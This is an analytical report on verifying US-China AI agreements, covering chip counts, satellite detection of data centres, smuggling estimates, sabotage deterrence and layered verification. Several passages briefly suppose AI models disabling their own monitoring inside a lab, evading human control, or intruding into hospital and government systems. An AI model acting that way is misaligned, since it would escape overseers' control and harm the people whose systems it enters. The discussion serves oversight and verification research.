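Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. Three rounds of talks on banning them failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. The same two governments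 signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, during this dispute.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Outsiders will struggle to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without studying its inner workings, and armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that they will refuse to let a rival study their systems that closely. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

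That goes further than their data. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is arguably one of these. An escalation agreement might also avoid having to separate military from civilian use, if its trigger is the total number of AI chips that a state owns. A trigger based on training compute would require inspectors to tell training from other work, which is difficult from outside.

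The integration of civilian and military uses is harder to avoid. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial site that needs a lot of power, but it may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes on the same chips. Someone checking how a state used the chips could learn which sites do national security work and how fast the state can mobilise computing power.

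A technology can also move out of the dead zone or towards it. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so the Americans could tell them apart and stopped demanding inspections. Governments might similarly keep military AI work in separate data centres, which would make the other centres safer to inspect. They would still have to convince each other that the military sites contained nothing relevant to the agreement.

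Nuclear verification has a better record than the sceptics' cases suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. For each type of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail, as when international inspectors concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system.

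Baker also found that states had tolerated a good deal of exposure. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. The two countries got there gradually, allowing inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying agreements on AI training would be no harder than what states have already done.

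The record counts only known failures, so it would miss a violation that stayed hidden. Nuclear technology is also a relatively favourable comparison. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted intrusive inspections because a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but not that they would learn about German tanks. Inspecting a large AI data centre could reveal far more. Baker's conclusion therefore depends on engineers finding ways to inspect chips without exposing the software and data on them.

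### How doubt can grow under inspection

Daley's main argument is that these difficulties make each other worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a threshold before it begins. An AI company fears that its reports will reveal more to the rival than whether it complied. For example, a series of routine reports might reveal how often it starts new experiments. The company therefore limits the data it provides, and the rival government becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and strengthens the company's original fear.

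Better AI could speed up this cycle, because a state must consider what its rival might extract from stored data with future systems. Daley warns that a technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement less likely. It could also make agreement more likely, since better analysis lets a monitor reach the same confidence from less data. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

The sceptics disagree about the role of politics. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that instruments can't determine how much uncertainty a government should accept, as disputes over nuclear tests showed. Coe and Vaynman think hawks can block agreements only because states refuse to allow monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. If they are right, a safer way to monitor would win the hawks over, but on Daley's view some hawks would respond by demanding more.

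Daley's remedy is to make evidence of compliance separable from the secrets around it, a property he calls "filterability". The equipment should report only the agreed fact, such as whether a training run exceeded the threshold, because a promise by inspectors to ignore everything else isn't enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Perfect separation would remove the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model and make a deal possible. So far, researchers working on privacy-preserving verification have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether such methods would work against a hostile state, and no method can stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with what they learn elsewhere.

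He also wants the two sides to test the equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976 on using seismic measurements to detect nuclear explosions. Over two decades, its members developed and tested methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They did not wait for their governments to agree on a ban, so much of the technical work was ready when serious negotiations began.

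The same history shows the limits of technical preparation. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not. AI negotiators also don't have twenty years. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises, to find out what each monitoring method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. He would have the testers agree in advance which forms of cheating to consider, and publish any uncertainty that remains, so that opponents can't keep inventing new technical objections.

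### When a small lead might become permanent

Monitoring helps only states that want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts this willingness ahead of the technical questions, because nobody can make a deal enforceable until both sides are seriously open to one. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, found that states have made arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so tension alone is a weak reason to expect failure. The sceptics' stronger argument is that being ahead in AI is unusually valuable.

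Daley thinks that two rivals can both benefit from advance warning if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. Each gives up a temporary advantage but avoids an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise. But if a state believes that a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, warning its rival could lose it the chance to gain that lead. A leading state would then have no reason to give the warning, even though its rival would welcome it.

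Daley considers an agreement that only requires notice, but an escalation agreement may also require the leading state to slow down. Such an agreement is likely to come under the most strain just as its trigger approaches, because AI R&D automation is both one of the strongest reasons for stricter rules and the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become permanent. Clear evidence that AI systems were rapidly improving their successors would therefore give the leading state a reason to break the agreement as well as a reason to honour it.

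Signing a deal while the trigger is still distant doesn't remove the temptation to abandon it later. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can end a deal openly by shutting out the monitors and then arming. The leading state would be less tempted if it seriously feared losing control of its own AI, since winning the race would then be dangerous for it too.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China, as the state that is behind, will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal.

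Whether an agreement keeps China in second place depends on what happens when the trigger is crossed. Suppose American models lead by 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and both countries' models gain 14 points a year, which puts China about nine months behind. If both countries must then halve their pace, China remains 10 points behind, but its lag grows to about 17 months. If they must instead stop at a common ceiling, China can catch up while American companies wait. Beijing has good reason to reject the equal slowdown, and Washington has good reason to reject the ceiling. A compromise would have to slow the leader more than the follower without erasing its whole lead.

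States have agreed to stay behind their rivals before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Resentment of the ratio grew in Japan, which announced in 1934 that it would leave. Twelve years would be a long time for an AI agreement to last, so the precedent is less discouraging than it looks. But Japan could catch up by building more ships after it left, and China might doubt that it could catch up after leaving an AI agreement.

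### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for rivals to restrain each other without first agreeing on anything, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage its projects. They can start with covert interference and, if that fails, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. A state that expects this should be less willing to make the bid. MAIM also gives the state in second place some power, because that state can hold back the leader without the leader's consent.

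Sabotage still requires a threshold that the saboteur can observe. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence needs red lines that, like a good trigger, are clear, monitorable and related to the unwanted action. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Researchers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a much lower threshold, even with METR working inside the company, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

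MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that automation increases gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it.

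Mistakes would be more dangerous under MAIM than under an escalation agreement. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, a false trigger under the agreement would lead to unnecessary inspections or limits. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that under MAIM, American officials could mistake such a stockpile for a push towards superintelligence and sabotage Chinese projects.

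In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

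The comparison with cyberattacks supports only part of their case. It suggests that a threat can work when nobody knows exactly where the line is. But a government with a vague threshold still needs to observe the activity it covers. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down the power grid, whereas automated research can take place unseen inside a company.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Deterrence would then rely on much the same indicators as an agreement based on inputs. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, since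 better chips and methods will keep changing what states have to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to cooperation rather than a replacement for it. Coe and Vaynman's model gives some support for this view, because the threat of sabotage makes going without a deal worse, so both sides have more to gain from reaching one. But the threat also makes inspections more dangerous. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets as well as to count chips, and a state that expected sabotage would have the same reason as Iraq to keep inspectors out.

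## What a rival can see without being let in

A state can watch a rival without sending in inspectors. Governments photograph each other's territory, read each other's trade statistics and recruit each other's officials, and an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably have to start from what they can learn this way. The limits on nuclear testing are a precedent. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive verification.

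### Three grades of method

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of checking on a rival by how much cooperation they need:

- National technical means need none. Wasil and his co-authors use the term broadly, for whistleblowers, energy use, customs records and financial transactions as well as satellites.
- Access-dependent methods need the rival's permission, because inspectors enter its data centres, chip factories or AI companies.
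- Hardware-dependent methods need chipmakers to add special functions, so that a chip reports where it is or raises an alarm if somebody uses it for forbidden work.

National technical means have a long record outside AI. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear sites and to plan its inspections. A private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high.

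All these methods have gaps. Energy data may be so coarse that it reveals only large violations, customs records don't include chips a country makes for itself, and a government can prevent its employees from talking to outsiders. Wasil and colleagues would therefore combine several methods, so that one covers what another misses.

### Finding data centres from above

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large AI data centre needs a lot of cooling machinery, most of it outdoors. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. It missed the four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

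A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43% of the largest commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of other commercial buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site a tenth as big can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or a hospital.

Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Some larger sites may also escape notice. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. A Trainium2, the version before the latest, has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so a building with tens of thousands of them would hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.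 The fans are missing because Amazon uses a different cooling design, not because it is trying to hide the sites, and Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Few researchers have studied deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a data center in a very unusual location would leave traces, because crews have to build it and keep repairing it.

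Satellite images can also lead to false alarms. A heavy power line shows that a site uses a great deal of electricity, but aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar lines. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much as 500 MW. A utility's records would help to tell these sites apart, but a rival would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get them. Satellites can narrow the search, but Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might still have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has converted one.

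### How much outsiders have already counted

Epoch has also tried to locate the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had found the sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million chips in its count.

The 15% figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing power by September 2026, and the share was 46% by 3 December. The 90% confidence interval for the latest figure runs from 30% to 79%, so the two-point rise since September means little. But Epoch, a small research institute working mostly from public sources, has roughly tripled its coverage in a year.

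Tracing chips to their owners is easier than finding buildings, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which all report to investors, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch traced more than three-quarters of the chips to specific companies. It attributed about a quarter of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

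The bound is less certain than it looks. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated both the "other owners" category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. This error was about as large as the quantity that might be hidden. Nobody had lied to Epoch, and a government trying to mislead a verifier could presumably cause bigger errors.

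Most of the sites Epoch has located are American. Epoch finds them through company announcements, local news, building permits and the air-quality permits that American sites need for their backup generators. Far less of this material is available for China. In a note on AI investment, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese computing power are lower bounds because the underlying data are opaque. China can therefore learn a good deal about American computing power from published sources, while the United States needs satellites, trade data and its knowledge of the chip supply chain to learn as much about China's.

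### A Chinese site seen from outside

A Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows what a foreign observer can work out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023. An image from June 2025 showed coloured streaks over some of the first AI building's cooling fans, which meant the fans were turning and the building was probably in use. Similar streaks appeared over a second building in May 2026 and a third in August. Epoch also noted water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front.

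To estimate the number of chips from pictures, Epoch counts the cooling units and estimates how much heat they can remove. That gives the power of the equipment inside. Epoch then works out which chips the owner probably had at the time and divides the total power by the power each chip uses. Its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, Epoch estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

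The estimate depends on the share of racks in use, which satellite images can't show. Epoch assumes about 76%, the rate given in a report on the area. If Huawei filled the remaining racks, the campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents but would look much the same from above.

The Horinger site, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, twice the figure assumed in the 10 MW rule. Another site using the same chips would cross 10 MW with about 5,000 H100-equivalents. As long as China relies on less efficient chips, its data centres are easier to see than American ones with the same computing power.

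Comparisons between sites can hold despite large errors in the estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger campus has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. If Horinger's true capacity were twice the estimate, its share would still be only 14%. A trigger requires more accurate estimates, because the parties need to know whether a national total has crossed a particular threshold.

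### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

That total is uncertain for China mainly because of smuggling. The United States bans the export of the best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by what each one probably sells. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

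The largest unknown is what share of smuggling anyone detects. Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, and for the same known cases, the low rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the high one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, but that the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025).

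The uncertainty is large enough to hide whether a trigger has been met. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. With smuggled chips, the total was between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If the two countries had set a trigger at two million, American officials could not have told from this evidence whether China had crossed it.

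Outsiders learned about the smuggling from paperwork rather than satellites. For example, Bloomberg reported that a cloud company in Singapore had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

Trade statistics can also hint at chip smuggling. China recorded imports of $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. China's customs service published the larger figure, perhaps because selling these chips is legal in China, so it had nothing to conceal. An agreement that imposed stricter rules when China's chip stock crossed a threshold would give China a reason to stop publishing such figures.

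Customs records don't help count chips made in China, because those chips never cross a border. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, the broker Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, without imported parts. If so, the estimates differ partly because they define a Chinese chip differently, and a treaty would have to settle on a definition.

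Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but more than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch based its forecast on Huawei's supply of memory, which includes stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Outsiders can therefore use China's supply of foreign memory to estimate its chip production, although this will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory.

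Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A count of chips inside China would miss all of it. The United States would not need China's help to monitor this capacity, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented chips unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

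### How much training fits below the detection limit

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on how much training a site of that size can do. Suppose 10,000 H100s each have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than 30 times the strictest of the bans that researchers have proposed, and about a thirtieth of the most permissive. The table applies the same assumptions to each threshold:

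| Threshold | Time 10,000 H100s would need | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290,000 | 290 MW |

Rivals could not enforce a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP with satellites alone, because a site far too small to stand out could break it within 100 days. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP in the same time would require nearly 30 times as many chips as the smallest site that observers can reliably find. A state could divide the chips among several locations, but it would then have more sites to keep secret. Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak speed, which halves the times and chip counts in the table but doesn't change the conclusion.

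The detection limit is therefore a bigger problem for bans than for escalation triggers. A trigger has to be higher than the training compute that leading developers already use, so any training run that crosses it needs a site large enough to see. This could change if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute. The parties would then want a lower trigger, and the sites that could cross it might no longer stand out.

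Even when a site is visible, a rival can estimate only how much training it could support. The 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. An observer cannot tell from satellite images whether Huawei used them to train one large model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions. The company that owns the chips may not be the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies.

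Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, and how they divide it between research, training and running models. Developers that publish a model's size and the amount of its training data, as DeepSeek did, also let outsiders calculate training compute. But developers publish these figures after training is over, and they can stop at any time. They would have a good reason to stop if a trigger on training compute depended on the figures.

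### Released and unreleased models

A rival can measure a released model's capabilities without inspecting any chips. Many Chinese models are available for anyone to download. American testers can run them on their own computers as often as they like, and can test them with the safeguards removed. American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and sell access. A Chinese tester who gets access can run the same benchmarks, but the company can watch the tests, block the account or refuse dangerous requests. The United States can therefore probably learn more about China's released models than China can about America's, though the reverse is true of data centres.

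Nobody outside a company can test a model it uses only internally, and those models matter most for AI R&D automation. A rival that relied on released models would have learned late about the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

This blind spot may grow as models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their latest models in June 2026 because of what those models could do in cyberattacks. If developers keep taking this sensible precaution, rivals will be least able to test the models most likely to cross a capability trigger.

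Some cooperation would require no access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Each country could then run the same tests on its own unreleased models. The other country would have to trust the reported results, but it would know what they meant.

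### Incidents and their victims

A rival's knowledge of an incident depends mostly on where the harm happens. If an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing can examine the damage directly. If the victim is in a third country, Beijing may hear about it from the victim or the press. If a model disables its monitoring inside the laboratory that built it, only the developer's employees witness it.

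Even a victim may not recognise what happened. Swedish workers who detected radioactive material from Chernobyl could tell that a reactor somewhere had released it, but a hospital that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether it is a person or an AI system, or whether an AI system acted alone or followed orders. OpenAI could answer those questions about its own models in July because it had records of what they did. A foreign victim without those records would know only that there had been a break-in.

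Whistleblowers could reveal some of the incidents that developers keep secret, and money can encourage them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. But they were reporting to their own government, and an engineer who told a rival government about an accident might be prosecuted as a spy. States could reduce that danger by agreeing to let their citizens report certain kinds of incident to a joint body, though few people would want to be the first to rely on that agreement.

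### Company accounts and official statistics

Economic signals are the easiest to get, because companies and governments publish them, but it is hard to work out what they show about AI. Nvidia tells investors much about its chip sales. Its competitor AMD said that it sold more than $5 billion worth of AI chips in 2024, but not how many. You et al. think its main model sold for $10,000 to $15,000, so if AMD had sold only that model, the total would be between about 330,000 and 500,000 chips. Google doesn't disclose how many AI chips it uses, so researchers estimate the number partly from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them.

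Chinese developers publish less, but outsiders can still make rough estimates. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Observers can also compare official figures with each other, as economists did with China's growth and energy use. Such comparisons may expose an exaggeration of several percentage points, but they are unlikely to show whether AI or something else caused a small change in employment.

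A rival could therefore track economic signals with little risk of missing a large change. But it would be relying on figures that the other government compiles, or at least allows to be published, and most of those figures reveal little about models that companies haven't released.

### What limited access would add

The main things a rival cannot see from outside are what the chips are doing and what unreleased models can do. States might allow a little access to check these if it did not expose everything else.

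Baker, whose study of nuclear treaties found that verification had usually worked, has since examined AI with several co-authors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Verifiers have to confirm that a state uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. Satellite images bear mainly on undeclared chips, and Baker and his co-authors treat them only as a supplement. They propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people:

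| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it has done | Each state must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network taps | A device copies the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Instruments measure things like power use, to estimate how much work the chips did | Analysis methods are unfinished |
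| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | A third party can't easily check the findings |

Suppose a company declares that it used a group of chips for 90 days to answer customers' questions and trained nothing. Network taps have recorded samples of the data that passed between the chips. A small set of computers that both governments trust repeats part of the declared work and compares the result with the samples. Power meters show how hard the chips worked. If the declared work would have taken 70 days at that rate, 20 days of computing are unexplained. The rival government receives only a result, such as "the samples match, but 22% of the work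 is unexplained", and never sees the model or the customers' data.

This is what Daley called filterability, the separation of evidence from secrets. It would help most with training compute, the indicator outsiders find hardest to observe. It could also extend capability evaluations to unreleased models, if the trusted computers ran agreed tests and reported only whether a model passed.

Several imperfect layers of monitoring can together provide strong evidence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal might need monitoring that detects 50% or 90% of violations, depending on the temptation to cheat. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, three layers would catch 87.5% and four would catch about 94%. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. That seems fair for a chip's internal log and an engineer's decision to report a violation, but a government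 that controls the building could interfere with both the taps and the power meters.

The layers based on people could start with relatively little preparation. The hardware layers are not ready, and Baker and his co-authors expect that states could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that badly designed verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. American-designed monitoring devices in a Chinese data centre would worry Beijing even if they did exactly what Washington said. Both sides would have to inspect the equipment before either could rely on it.

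The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a similar arrangement. States would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in their data centres and build one shared data centre, checked by both sides, for the confidential analysis. Harack and his colleagues think this could work for large data centres, but they are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed rules would face severe political obstacles.

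Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept equipment designed entirely by the other. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing, and the paper does not bind any government.

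Engineers have started to build some of the equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so a verifier can rerun samples of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100s in a research cluster and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes both projects, so this account comes from people with an interest in the projects' success.

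Amodo lists some claims that such systems might check, for example that a group of chips is only running models and not training them, or that a model in use inside a company is the same one that passed certain tests. A reliable way to check either claim would close a large gap in what rivals can now see. But the pilots cover only racks, while Horinger alone has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The pilots also involve owners who want the monitoring to work.

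A test between governments would be more convincing. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model. It helped settle a dispute over how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both countries ratified in 1990. An AI version could begin with one old cluster in each country, running models whose secrets no longer matter.

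### The five indicators ranked by visibility

Until such tools exist, chip stocks are the most visible of the five indicators, because a rival can compare several sources that the other government doesn't fully control. Economic signals are easier to read but come second, because a rival has fewer ways to check them. Capability evaluations and incidents come next, though their order is debatable, since a government might learn of a serious accident before it could test the model involved. Training compute comes last because outsiders can usually calculate only an upper limit.

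| Rank | Indicator | What a rival can see from outside | What stays hidden | What limited access would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip stocks | Most large data centres, chip sales and trade | Small or concealed sites, many smuggled chips, exact Chinese production | A checked opening declaration |
| 2 | Economic signals | Listed companies' accounts, trade data, official statistics | Private companies' accounts, the value of internal use, errors in official figures | Little, apart from company records |
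| 3 | Capability evaluations | Test results for released models | Unreleased models and restricted abilities | Agreed tests on internal models, with only the result disclosed |
| 4 | Incident reports | Harm to the rival itself, and harm that other victims report | Accidents inside companies, and often the cause of visible ones | Logs, interviews and protected whistleblowers |
| 5 | Training compute | An upper limit from the size of a site, and figures that developers publish | What the chips are actually doing | Checks on declared work and on unexplained chip use |

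## How early each indicator moves

Chip holdings are the easiest of the five indicators to see from outside. They also move before most of the others, because a company needs chips before it can train a model. But an early indicator helps only if it leaves enough time to respond and still predicts the danger, and better training methods have made chip holdings a less reliable predictor.

### From chip order to economic effect

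A leading AI model usually begins with an order for chips. The buyer installs the chips in a data centre, trains a model on them, and tests and uses the model internally. After release come most of the harm and economic change that the model causes. The durations here come from recent cases and vary a great deal:

| Event | Time it takes | Indicator that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order | Comes first | Investment, the earliest economic signal |
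| Installed cluster | 4 to 20 months to build | Chip stocks |
| Training run | 3 to 4 months for the largest | Training compute |
| Internal model | 1 to 7 months before release | Capability evaluations by the developer |
| Release | Immediate | Capability evaluations by outsiders |
| Incident | No fixed time | Incident reports |
| Economic effect | A year or more after release | Employment and output |

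Building takes longest when the buyer starts with an empty site. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, the first satellite image of an AI building in use came 20 months after the land was cleared. A buyer who already has a suitable building can go much faster. In 2024, the AI company xAI said it had set up 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. It also puts five to six months between two of OpenAI's 2026 models, Spud and GPT-6.2, so work other than the training run may have added only one to three months. OpenAI used to wait longer between training and release. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

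A count of chips can show when a training run becomes possible but not when it will start. A company that installs a cluster in January might train a dangerous model on it that spring, or two years later, after training several harmless ones. It is also hard to say how early incidents occur relative to other indicators, because they can happen before a model is released, as when an internal OpenAI model entered an Australian government service.

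### How much warning is left

Lead time overstates how much warning governments get, because their own procedures use some of it up:

useful warning = lead time − (time to observe + time to certify + time to decide)

Observing means obtaining the reading, certifying means getting both governments to accept it, and deciding includes ordering companies to comply.

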